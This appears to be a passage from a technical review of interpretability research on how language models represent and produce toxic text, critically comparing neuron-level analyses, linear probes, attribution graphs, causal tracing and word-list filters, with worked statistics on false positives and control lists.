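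Yang and colleagues note that the same four groups appear in every model. This is unavoidable because the groups are the possible combinations of signs, so any neuron whose contribution falls belongs to one of them unless its activation changes sign. The patching results are more informative because they show that small changes along the probe direction, spread over about half of the neurons, can reproduce most of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues' editing method, which is based on this finding, worked about as well when they replaced the probe with a direction made from a few toxic and harmless words.

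### Neurons that promote toxic words in reverse

A negative activation reverses a neuron's token ranking, so Yang and colleagues flipped the signs of the value vectors of anti-toxic-aligned neurons and decoded them again. In GPT-2 medium, the top tokens for the flipped vector of neuron 1882 in layer 10 include "maniac", "thug" and "f\*cking". In Llama 3.1, the top tokens for the flipped vector of neuron 14671 in layer 25 are variants of "f\*ck" and "sh\*t".

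Both neurons promote toxic words whenever their activations are negative. A count of the original vector's top 50 tokens would miss these words, and a ranking by similarity to the probe would put both neurons near the bottom. Negative activations are common. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, 87% of GPT-2 medium's neurons had a negative average activation, as did about half of the neurons in the three larger models.

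In GPT-2, each such neuron has a small effect because GELU outputs never fall below about −0.17. The gated layers of the larger models have no such lower limit.

### Requiring a neuron to be active

In their study of DPO in mGPT, Li and colleagues also required a toxic neuron to be active when the model generates toxic text. They ranked all 196,608 value vectors by similarity to a toxicity probe and kept the top 100 as potential sources of toxicity. Then they ran the model on English prompts that lead to toxic text and averaged each neuron's activation over the next 20 tokens. They counted the 36 neurons with an average above zero as actual sources.

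Yang and colleagues' 128 neurons in GPT-2 medium also included 36 with positive activations, a coincidence since the models differ. These made up 28% of the set, compared with 13% of all neurons in the model. Neurons close to the probe are more likely than others to be active on these prompts, which is some evidence that the probe picks out relevant neurons. But the other 72% of the set did not have positive activations, so most neurons a researcher would call toxic from their weights alone were not pushing towards toxicity when the model generated text.

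The average can miss a neuron that is strongly active on a few prompts and slightly negative on the rest, even though one strong activation may be enough to produce a slur. Li and colleagues' criteria also exclude neurons that promote toxic words when their activation is negative, because both their activation and their similarity to the probe are too low. Ranking neurons by the product of activation and projection would include them.

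Some of the 36 neurons in mGPT promote words that aren't obscene. The top tokens of one include "corrupt", "propaganda" and "fraud" in several languages. Another promotes "insult", "accusations" and "Satan" along with "Obama" and "politician". Selecting neurons with a list of swearwords would miss both, while a probe trained on heated Wikipedia discussions could easily select them.

Li and colleagues then lowered the activations of the 36 neurons by a constant amount while the model generated text. Average toxicity across 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues obtained by patching a similar number of neurons in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues moved each activation only as far as DPO had moved it, while a constant offset can push it far below that level. Lowering each activation by γ subtracts γ**v**ᵢ from the residual stream regardless of the prompt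 or the neuron's original activation, so it amounts to steering with a fixed vector.

DPO also lowered the activations of these neurons in all 17 languages. Li and colleagues think this is why training on English text reduces toxicity in the other languages. But in GPT-2 medium, a similar drop reproduced only about a fifth of DPO's effect. Researchers could test how much of the effect in mGPT comes from the 36 neurons by patching their activations to post-DPO levels.

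## Recognising toxic text and producing it

A word count and a probe can give different results for the same model, both correct, because they measure different things. A probe trained on labelled comments detects toxic text in the model's input, while vocabulary projection detects whether a component promotes toxic words. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a prompt that quotes a toxic message from a harassment report and then ends with "The platform". The model may well continue with "removed", in which case its hidden state contains information about toxicity but promotes a harmless word.

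A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first dimension of the residual stream is high when the text contains an insult, and the second is high when an insult would fit as the next word. The unembedding row for "removed" is (1, 0) and the row for "idiot" is (0, 2). After the harassment report, the residual stream is (3, 0), so "removed" scores 3 and "idiot" scores 0. After a shouting match that ends in "you are such an", it is (3, 2), so "removed" still scores 3 but "idiot" scores 4. A probe with the direction (1, 0) gives both texts a score of 3, which is correct because both contain insults.

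### Reading and writing in the same neuron

In their study of mGPT, Li and colleagues describe the neurons behind toxic output as having two properties. Their key vectors respond to prompts that lead to toxic continuations, and their value vectors encode toxic concepts. A neuron can have one of these properties without the other.

| | Value vector promotes toxic words | Value vector promotes other words |
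|---|---|---|
| Key vector responds to toxic text | answers abuse with abuse | responds to abuse with words like "removed" |
| Key vector responds to other text | introduces abuse after a harmless prompt | unrelated to toxicity |

One method ranks neurons by how well their activations separate toxic from harmless comments, which finds the neurons in the upper row. Another counts toxic words among the tokens that value vectors promote, which finds the neurons in the left-hand column. Only neurons that both activate on toxic text and promote toxic words appear in both lists.

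The distinction between recognising and producing text also applies to sparse autoencoder features. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder turns the active features back into a residual stream vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as "discriminative/detective" and the decoder as generative. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output, and gives a method for finding those that work for steering. The Qwen Team's toxicity classifier uses only the encoder's activations, so its accuracy is not evidence of how its features affect what the model writes.

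Recognition and production are still linked in some neurons. Suau and colleagues chose neurons purely for how well they detect toxic comments, and weakening those neurons made the output less toxic. Their method grew out of earlier work that made a model generate text about a concept by fixing the neurons that best detect it at their average peak response to texts containing that concept.

### Tracing a probe score back to its causes

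Palit and colleagues developed Concept-Targeted Attribution to compare how a model recognises toxic text with how it produces it, using the same prompt. The method builds on attribution graphs, which interpretability researchers use to explain why a model predicts a particular next token.

To build an attribution graph, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce each MLP's output from a small number of active features:

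MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ **d**ᵢ + **b**

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, **d**ᵢ is the direction that the feature writes, and **b** is a constant. The activation is usually zero. Palit and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature detected at one layer can also write to the MLP outputs of later layers, so the graph doesn't repeat the feature at every layer it passes through.

The method fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on a given prompt. This makes each feature's effect on later features linear and easy to calculate. The features form the nodes of the graph, and their effects on one another form the edges. The researchers keep only the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final target.

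In an ordinary graph the target is the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues also built graphs with a probe score as the target:

S = **θ** · **x**_ℓ

**θ** is the probe direction and **x**_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. The rest of the construction is the same, so a researcher can compare the two graphs for one prompt to see which features they share.

The probe direction is the difference between the average activations of toxic and non-toxic sentences, scaled to length 1. Palit and colleagues took the activations at the last token of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions. On held-out sentences, the probes were 90.0% accurate at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and 90.9% accurate at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 1B, where guessing would give 50%. These probes used a direction corrected for the covariance of the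 activations. In their graphs, Palit and colleagues traced the uncorrected difference, which may be a somewhat worse classifier.

### Removing one set of features at a time

Palit and colleagues built both graphs for 50 toxic prompts and grouped the features by whether they appeared only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both. They then removed each group and recorded the probe score and the model's most likely next token.

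| Features removed | Gemma: number | Gemma: probe score | Gemma: next tokens changed | Llama: number | Llama: probe score | Llama: next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 102.5 | 0% | – | 0.43 | 0% |
| Only in the probe graph | about 190 | 41.3 | 0% | about 244 | −0.10 | 0% |
| Only in the token graph | about 347 | 101.8 | 100% | about 203 | 0.43 | 100% |
| In both graphs | about 166 | 36.5 | 38% | about 169 | 0.67 | 78% |

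In Gemma, removing the probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% but changed none of the next tokens, while removing the token-only features changed every next token but barely affected the score. This is causal evidence that a toxicity probe can measure something that doesn't affect the model's next word.

Some of this separation comes from how the sets are defined. A feature is in the probe-only set because tracing showed that it mattered to the probe and not to the token, so removing it should leave the token unchanged. Any token-only features from the last few layers also can't affect a score read at layer 22, whatever they represent. But these definitions didn't guarantee the result. When Palit and colleagues did the same with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma, removing the probe-only features changed 25% of next tokens. They don't report the effect of removing an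 equal number of random active features, which would show how easily the next token changes.

A token can change without being toxic or becoming less toxic. If the most probable next word is "removed" and the researchers take away several hundred features that support it, "deleted" may come next, which counts as a change. The token graph therefore represents the production of whatever word was most likely, and Palit and colleagues didn't measure whether either removal made the text more or less toxic. To study toxic output, researchers could choose prompts for which the most probable next word is an insult, then let the altered model write a full continuation. The probability of a slur further down the ranking can also change a lot while the most probable word stays the same.

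Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and generating text use "causally non-overlapping circuits". Their results don't support so strong a claim. About 166 of the 356 features in Gemma's probe graph (47%) are also in its token graph, and in Llama the share is 41%. Removing the shared features lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 66 points, slightly more than removing the probe-only ones did. Removing the shared features in Llama raised the score, which suggests that many of them had been holding it down. Both models are small, with about two billion and one billion parameters, and recognition and production may be more or less closely linked in larger ones.

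Removing the probe-only features changed 0% of next words, which counts against the idea that the model writes "removed" in the harassment report because it uses those features to recognise the abuse. The probe-only features may still affect later words, or the shared features may lead the model to write "removed". For the immediate next word, the probe-only features appear to be unused information, which can mislead anyone who relies on probe accuracy.

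### A toxicity probe that responds mainly to words

Palit and colleagues also looked for the features that determine how confidently the probe classifies a prompt. They recorded which of 100 common features were present in each of 100 prompts, then used them in a regression to predict the probe's margin (its score minus the threshold). For toxicity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.66 at every layer of Gemma and reached 0.86 at layer 10.

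Two features from the first layer account for most of this signal. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swearwords and slurs. Each appears in roughly half of the prompts, and when either is active, the predicted margin shifts by more than 17 points. A third feature, from layer 5, responds to descriptions of harm and contributes a little.

So the probe seems to rely heavily on vocabulary. Palit and colleagues had chosen ParaDetox to prevent this. They argue that because the two sentences in a pair are about the same thing, a probe can't use topical keywords and has to detect the intent to harm. But people usually clean up a toxic sentence by removing the offensive words, which makes those words the most consistent difference between the classes. A lexical baseline would probably do very well on such data.

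The description of the swearword feature is doubtful. The feature was active in 87 of 100 film reviews, almost equally so in favourable and unfavourable ones. Few film reviews contain slurs, so the feature must respond to something broader, perhaps informal or opinionated writing.

The shape of a graph also predicts how accurate the probe is. Palit and colleagues used 35 statistics of each graph, such as how strongly influence is concentrated in a few features, to predict probe accuracy across the layers of Gemma for four concepts. The rank correlation was 0.91, against 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. After they subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.59, so depth alone explains a good deal of the variation within a concept. In Llama, the corresponding correlation for graph shape was only 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero.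 Palit and colleagues suggest that graph shape could show how well a model represents a concept without labels, but building the graph requires a probe direction, which comes from labelled sentences.

### Four pairings of text and hidden state

Waldis and colleagues approached the distinction between recognising and producing from another side. In aligned probing, they have a model continue a prompt 25 times and score the prompt and the continuations with Perspective API. They average the hidden states at each layer over the prompt's tokens and, separately, over the continuation's tokens. A linear probe then predicts a toxicity score from one of these averages, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores measures how strongly the layer encodes that toxicity. With two kinds of hidden state and two kinds of toxicity, there are four pairings:

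| Pairing | Hidden states of | Predicted toxicity | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the prompt | the prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | the continuation | the prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | the continuation | the continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | the prompt | the most toxic continuation | 0.67 |

The correlations are averages over six pre-trained models and six attributes, including profanity and threats. The whole study includes over 100,000 probing runs on more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama, Mistral and Aya families.

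The Input pairing measures recognition, while the Output pairing measures a mix of recognition and production. A language model takes each word it writes as input, so once it has written an insult, the later hidden states are computed from text that contains the insult. A probe can detect it there just as it would in a prompt. Wehner and Fritz's measurements also mix the two, because they averaged the activations over all the tokens that Gemma generated. A probe on the hidden state just before the first toxic word would come closer to measuring production.

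In the Backward pairing the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe can only use what precedes the output. But a probe that only recognised toxic prompts would still predict toxic output fairly well, because toxic prompts lead to more toxic continuations. In these models the expected maximum toxicity was 0.61 after toxic prompts and 0.25 after others. Testing whether the hidden state still predicts output among prompts with the same toxicity score would distinguish predicting toxic output from recognising toxic prompts.

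The Forward result shows that recognition persists after the prompt ends, since the hidden states of the continuation carry as much information about the prompt's toxicity as about the continuation's. The information about the prompt builds up over about six layers to a correlation of 0.60, which is consistent with attention gradually copying it from the prompt.

Models also encoded threats less strongly than general toxicity. Information about sexually explicit content peaked in the lower layers, while information about identity attacks peaked around layer 7. Identity attacks depend more on context, and models need more layers to combine words.

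### Do models that recognise more produce less?

Waldis and colleagues report that models which encode input toxicity more strongly write less toxic text. They compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six models. On toxic prompts, the correlation between Forward encoding and output toxicity was as low as −0.89, depending on the layer. For Backward encoding the correlation was positive, reaching 0.71, so the less toxic models encoded less about their own future output.

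These correlations mostly reflect the difference between two groups of models. On toxic prompts, the six pre-trained models had expected maximum toxicity between 0.58 and 0.63, and the six instruction-tuned ones between 0.21 and 0.42. Whether a model is instruction-tuned is, by itself, correlated with these scores at −0.94. Instruction tuning also increased the encoding of input toxicity, so it could have produced the −0.89 correlation by changing encoding and output toxicity independently. Correlations within each group would be more informative, though six models are too few for a firm answer.

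The Backward result may have a purely statistical cause. Instruction-tuned models rarely write very toxic text, so their output scores probably vary less. A narrow range lowers a correlation even if the hidden states predict the output just as well. If the spread of scores halved and the relationship stayed the same, a correlation of 0.67 would drop to about 0.41.

Two other results from the same study are evidence against this. Across the six attributes, models produced more of the kinds of toxicity that they encoded more strongly, with correlations of up to 0.81. Single words probably explain this, since a swearword is easy both to recognise and to repeat. The DPO-trained models show more directly that stronger recognition is not necessary for less toxic output. DPO reduced the toxicity of Llama 2 from 0.63 to 0.33 and of Llama 3 from 0.63 to 0.29, but these models encoded less about toxicity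 in all four pairings. They also encoded less about the length of the prompt, so DPO had made the hidden states less informative in general.

Waldis and colleagues tested for causation by skipping one layer at a time in the pre-trained OLMo model. They chose layers 2 to 10 because these encode toxicity strongly. Skipping a layer raised expected maximum toxicity by 2.0 points on average, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100, and skipping layer 7 raised it by 6.2 points. The score for profanity rose by up to 16 points, while the score for threats hardly changed. They conclude that information about input toxicity causes models to write less toxic text.

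Skipping a layer removes everything that layer does, including its processing of grammar and meaning. Toxicity could rise because the model uses the context less well and relies on common phrases from the prompt. Waldis and colleagues report no check of fluency in this experiment, and they didn't skip any of the later layers, which encode less about toxicity. If skipping layer 25 had raised toxicity just as much, the information about toxicity in the skipped layer couldn't explain the increase. Removing only the probe direction from the residual stream, and leaving the rest of the layer in place, would be a cleaner test.

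That differs from subtracting the probe direction, as Lee and colleagues did to make GPT-2 less toxic. Subtracting the same vector from every hidden state lowers every probe score by the same amount, so the probe still ranks the texts in the same order and the information remains. Their result shows that moving the hidden states towards the non-toxic side reduces toxicity. This can happen with or without a loss of information, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that recognition restrains toxic output.

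### Toxic memories in GPT-2 XL

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of toxic output in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They selected about 1,298 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that have toxicity scores below 0.5 but whose continuations average above 0.5. One example is "if you grab a woman by the".

They used causal tracing, which earlier researchers had developed to find where models store facts. It takes three runs:

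1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations and the probability of the first toxic token.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the most toxic phrase in the prompt. The probability of the toxic token falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the original activations at one position. The amount by which the probability recovers is the indirect effect of those activations.

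For most prompts, the indirect effect was largest in the first six MLP layers. Das and colleagues interpret this as evidence that early layers store toxic memories, with the phrase in the prompt as the key and the toxic word as the value. The location is approximate because, in their plotted example, they restored the MLP outputs of ten layers at a time.

Although the tracing targets a toxic word in the output, it may measure how the model processes the prompt rather than how it produces toxic text. The noise destroys the model's representation of a phrase in the prompt, and early MLP layers may simply be where the model processes that phrase's meaning. Restoring them would then bring back any continuation that depends on the phrase, toxic or not. Tracing harmless continuations of the same prompts would test this.

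Das and colleagues then edited the model's weights to see whether the traced layers were the right ones to change. They used MEMIT, a method for replacing stored facts, to make the model answer with a fixed refusal.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several chosen by causal tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several chosen at random | 28.6% | 106.1 |
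| Several chosen at random from the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity far more than editing the traced ones, at about the same perplexity. The larger reduction was partly due to broken text. After one random edit, the model repeated "provocative prompts" over and over, and GPT-3.5 rated the text from randomly edited models as less coherent. Still, the traced layers were clearly not the only ones where an edit could reduce toxicity.

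Editing the traced layers worked better when the researchers deleted memories, by changing the weights to make the toxic token less likely, instead of replacing them. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic with a perplexity of 102.4, while deletion in random early layers left 19.4% toxic with a perplexity of 125.9. Tracing therefore seems to help researchers more with limiting damage to the model than with finding where toxicity comes from.

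### Early layers or late ones

Studies have located toxicity in almost every part of the network. One of the most recent is *DSCD* (2025), which presents a method that reduces toxicity by comparing next-word predictions decoded from different layers. The table lists it with the other studies.

| Study | Model and number of layers | What the study measured | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 | recovery of a toxic word after noise in the prompt | first 6 layers |
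| Waldis and colleagues | six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | how well a probe predicts toxicity scores | first third |
| Shaik and colleagues | several models | how clearly toxic and harmless comments form clusters | 60% to 80% of the way through |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 | steepest rise in the probe score | layer 22 |
| Palit and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, 16 | steepest rise in the probe score | layer 14 |
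| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 24 | value vectors close to a toxicity probe | examples in layers 12, 16 and 19 |
| *DSCD* | Llama 2 7B, 32; Mistral 7B, 32; Qwen2 7B, 28 | words decoded from intermediate layers | layers 28, 31 and 27 |

Measures of how the model processes the prompt locate toxicity at the earliest points in the network. A linear probe on the averaged word embeddings, before the first layer, gives each word a fixed score, so it is a lexical baseline. Only the improvement from this baseline to the best layer shows what the model adds by combining words.

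Measures based on output words favour late layers, where vocabulary projection is more accurate. A model may also select a toxic word only near its final layers. Waldis and colleagues think both kinds of result are correct because lower layers compute rich information about toxicity and upper layers turn it into words.

Palit and colleagues' results from a single model, Gemma, can support either answer. Probes could detect toxicity from the early layers on, and the two most informative features were in the first layer, but the average probe score of toxic sentences rose most steeply at layer 22. They take the steepest rise as the point where the model is actively building the concept, and argue that probes can succeed at other layers by using information carried over from earlier ones. However, the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, which increases its dot product with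 a direction of length 1. A late jump could therefore reflect longer vectors instead of a clearer toxicity signal. Dividing each score by the length of the residual stream would help to distinguish the two.

Some of the disagreement reflects differences between models. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) compares activations on toxic and cleaned-up sentences and finds the strongest differences in layers 1 to 5 of Qwen 2.5, but other patterns in other models.

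## False positives

A word count produces a false positive when it gives a component a high toxicity score for promoting harmless words, and a probe produces one when it flags a harmless text. In moderation, such an error gets someone's harmless comment removed, while in interpretability it can lead a researcher to report a "toxic neuron" and switch off a component the model needs for ordinary writing.

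### Why word lists flag harmless components

A toxic-token list labels a token as toxic wherever it occurs, so several kinds of error can make an ordinary component look toxic. The components in this table are invented.

| Cause of the error | Example | False finding | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sense | "sex" on a registration form | a neuron for personal details looks pornographic | look for "age" and "nationality" nearby in the ranking |
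| Medical and anatomical terms | "rectum" | an anatomy neuron looks obscene | count unlisted terms such as "kidney" |
| Identity terms | "lesbian" | a neuron for social groups looks hateful | count the names of other groups |
| Mild insults | "lazy", "foolish" | a head that promotes adjectives looks toxic | count neutral adjectives |
| Word pieces | "anal" as the start of "analgesic" | a neuron for technical vocabulary looks obscene | let the model continue from the piece |

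Most of these checks compare listed words with unlisted words of the same kind. If a neuron promotes "kidney" as strongly as "rectum", it promotes anatomical terms in general. Word pieces need a different check because vocabulary projection shows only the piece. A researcher can append the piece to a prompt, let the model finish the word several times, and count how often the completed word is offensive.

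Multi-word entries cause a related problem. According to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), the entries on LDNOOBW, one of the two lists behind DART, are one to five words long. No single token can match a five-word phrase, but if a researcher splits the phrases into words, a pornographic expression such as "barely legal" adds "barely" and "legal" to the list.

Instead of counting every listed token as 1, a researcher could weight it by how often it occurs in toxic text:

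score = Σ_w [P(toxic | w) − P(toxic)]

The sum runs over the listed tokens in the top 50. P(toxic | w) is the share of labelled comments containing *w* that raters called toxic, and P(toxic) is the toxic share of all labelled comments. If 10% of all comments are toxic, a slur with a share of 90% adds 0.8, and "lazy", with a share of 25%, adds 0.15. The weights reduce errors from mild insults and from words that also have harmless senses. They don't help with identity terms, which get a high weight if the labelled data contain many attacks on the group they name.

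### What word lists remove from web text

The best figures on these errors come from audits of training data. Google researchers used LDNOOBW to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, by discarding every page that contained a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made with every filter except this one. The word list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were more than three times as long on average as the remaining ones (about 1,400 tokens against 427). Length alone could explain much of this difference, because longer pages have more words that might match the list.

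The auditors sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages weren't necessarily harmless, since a page about politics can contain slurs. The team also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages inoffensive or non-sexual. By that count, the filter correctly removed most of these pages but also removed many harmless ones, including some about same-sex marriage and dating.

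The largest differences were between dialects. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues assigned the dialects with a statistical model trained on tweets. That model relies on vocabulary, so slang or swearing may itself have led it to label a page as African American English, which would exaggerate the gap.

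This filter also affects what researchers find inside models. A model trained on C4 has seen few of the listed words, even in harmless uses, so it has had little chance to learn good vectors for them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues used C4 to train their model without 4chan data. If their version of C4 was filtered this way, the filter may be one reason that model's probe direction had fewer toxic words nearby.

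Different lists make different mistakes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares the C4 list with one derived from Hatebase, a database of slurs. The words that most often trigger the C4 list are about pornography, such as "sex". For the Hatebase list they include "slaves" and "blacks", so that list could flag a history of the slave trade as racist. The Hatebase list removes less than 1% of sentences, which limits how much it can wrongly remove but also how much toxic text it can find.

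In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested word lists and two trained classifiers on web sentences, many of which mention a gender or a region of origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure is not a false positive rate for toxicity, because the students had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

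The same audit gives some idea of what lists and classifiers miss. MD-Judge, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, checked 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters and put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. Some of these are probably false alarms, because the students would have kept 91.3% of what MD-Judge and two similar models flagged. Dodge and colleagues give innuendo and microaggressions (everyday slights against members of a group) as examples of hostility that can be expressed without any listed word. Adding more words to a list would catch some of it but also produce more false positives.

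### How many toxic neurons chance produces

Even a perfect list produces chance hits. Suppose 500 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are on it, and a neuron's top ten tokens are a random draw. The probability of at least one listed token is:

1 − (1 − 500/50,257)¹⁰ = 9.5%

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so about 9,350 of them would qualify as toxic without any connection to toxicity. A stricter threshold removes most of these:

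| Listed tokens among the top ten | Probability for one neuron | Neurons expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.5% | 9,350 |
| At least 2 | 0.42% | 415 |
| At least 3 | 0.011% | 11 |

With the top 50 tokens instead of the top ten, the expected number of listed tokens per ranking is 50 × 500 / 50,257 = 0.5. Pettyjohn and colleagues found the same average with the full lens across all heads of GPT-2. If their list matched about 500 GPT-2 tokens, the average head would produce no more listed tokens than chance. Their five strongest heads would still be well above chance, with 36% of the 13,586 hits over 200 prompts, or 4.9 hits per ranking.

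Real rankings differ from random draws because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar unembedding rows, so they rise and fall together. Suppose every token has a twin, such as the same word with a leading space, and twins always rank next to each other. A top ten then consists of five pairs, and the probability that at least one pair is on the word list is 1 − (1 − 0.00995)⁵ = 4.9%. Fewer neurons have any hit than under random draws, but each one that does has at least two. About 4,790 neurons would therefore pass the threshold of two hits, compared with 415 in the table. Merging the variants of each word before counting removes this effect, but different words with similar meanings, such as "idiot" and "moron", would still rise together.

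Token frequency can also cause false positives. Training updates the rows of common tokens far more often than those of rare ones, so the two groups of rows can differ in length and direction. Many slurs are both rare and informal. If a neuron promotes rare or informal words in general, it would have more toxic tokens in its top ten than the formula predicts, even if it promotes slurs no more than other such words.

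### Building a control list

A control list estimates how many hits to expect from words that resemble the toxic ones in frequency and form but are harmless. It takes these steps:

1. Count how often each token occurs in a large sample of ordinary text.
2. For each toxic word, draw a random harmless word of similar frequency with the same number of single-token variants.
3. Count the control tokens in every neuron's ranking, exactly as for the toxic list.
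4. Repeat with 1,000 different control lists.

For one neuron chosen in advance, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,001, where *b* is the number of control lists that score at least as high as the toxic list. This test isn't enough for a search through all 98,304 neurons, because about 98 of them would reach the smallest possible p-value (about 0.001) by chance.

For a search, it is more useful to compare how many neurons the lists flag:

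share of false positives ≈ neurons flagged by the average control list / neurons flagged by the toxic list

If the toxic list flags 1,200 neurons and the control lists flag 900 on average, about three quarters of the "toxic" neurons are probably false positives. Raising the threshold until the controls flag almost none leaves a smaller but more credible set.

A list of insults will often produce more high counts than a list of random control words, because insults share a theme and models tend to have neurons for all sorts of themes. To test whether toxicity differs from other themes, researchers also need themed lists of the same size and word frequency, such as foods or sports. If the food list flags as many neurons as the toxic list, the model has ordinary neurons for insults and no unusual concentration of toxicity.

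Comparisons between two models also need a control. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method for finding out what fine-tuning taught a model by looking for tokens whose scores rise afterward. In some experiments, researchers trained models on false facts mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Adding more pretraining text often made pornographic words more prominent in the results and words related to the false facts less prominent. One suggested explanation is that earlier instruction tuning had suppressed the pornographic words and the ordinary web text brought them back. Someone counting toxic words could wrongly conclude that the false facts had made the model more toxic. A control model fine-tuned on the pretraining text alone would expose the mistake.

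### The "toxic head" that promotes adjectives

An attention head that completes descriptions can look toxic because many insults are adjectives. After the DART prompt "I don't like you because you are", a head that helps choose the next word may well promote adjectives of every kind. Suppose 150 of the 500 listed tokens are adjectives, and GPT-2 has 3,000 adjective tokens. If a head's top 50 tokens were random adjectives, they would include an average of 50 × 150 / 3,000 = 2.5 listed tokens, which is five times the average for random tokens, even though the head has no preference for insults.

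A researcher can expose the error by changing both the list and the prompt. This table uses invented numbers for how many adjectives of each kind two heads might have among their top 50 tokens.

| Head and prompt | Insults | Other negative adjectives | Neutral and positive adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, "I don't like you because you are" | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Head A, "I like you because you are" | 3 | 3 | 32 |
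| Head B, "I don't like you because you are" | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Head B, "I like you because you are" | 1 | 1 | 25 |

Head A promotes adjectives whatever the prompt, while head B promotes insults when the sentence is hostile. Counting the toxic words each head promotes on the hostile prompt flags both, because even 3 hits is six times the 0.5 expected by chance. Comparing toxic and non-toxic prompts would avoid flagging head A only if both sets call for adjectives equally often. If toxic prompts end in "you are" more often, head A will still look toxic.

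### Probes that flag harmless requests

Trained classifiers also mistake harmless text for toxic text. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, a classifier trained on Jigsaw data flagged a sentence about scraping skin to examine a wart.

Wang, Wei and colleagues studied probes meant to detect malicious requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, in *False Sense of Security* (2025). They trained the probes on the last token's activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets.

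The researchers then tested the probes on the harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too readily. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words. The probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts, probably because the harmless training examples were ordinary instructions and questions, which rarely contain words like "kill". A probe could therefore separate the two classes by such words alone.

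Phrasing also caused false positives in the probes. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions for two of the datasets, the false positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%.

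Better training data reduce false positives but don't eliminate them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93 on types of prompt left out of training. On OR-Bench, another test of excessive refusal, they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sound harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions from another source. Testing only on ordinary instructions would therefore have revealed few false positives.

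The threshold didn't transfer between datasets either. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A false positive rate therefore applies to a specific combination of probe, threshold and set of texts.

These studies concern requests for harmful help, which can be perfectly polite. Toxicity depends much more on wording. The word "kill" is only a clue that a request is dangerous, but an insult aimed at the reader is toxic in itself, so a toxicity probe that relies on vocabulary will often be right. Many toxicity probes are also trained on harmless comments from the same websites as the toxic ones, and some of these harmless comments contain swearing and argument. For both reasons, the figure of 40% to 80% can't be applied to toxicity probes. The errors can still have the same cause, because training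 on harmless texts that rarely contain swearwords doesn't teach a probe to treat friendly swearing as harmless.

A similar test for toxicity would pair sentences that share a word, such as "This soup is f\*cking great" and "You are f\*cking useless", and leave both out of the training data. A researcher could add pairs with anatomical terms and names of groups, then report the false positive rate for each kind of word.

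### Comparing probes with lexical baselines

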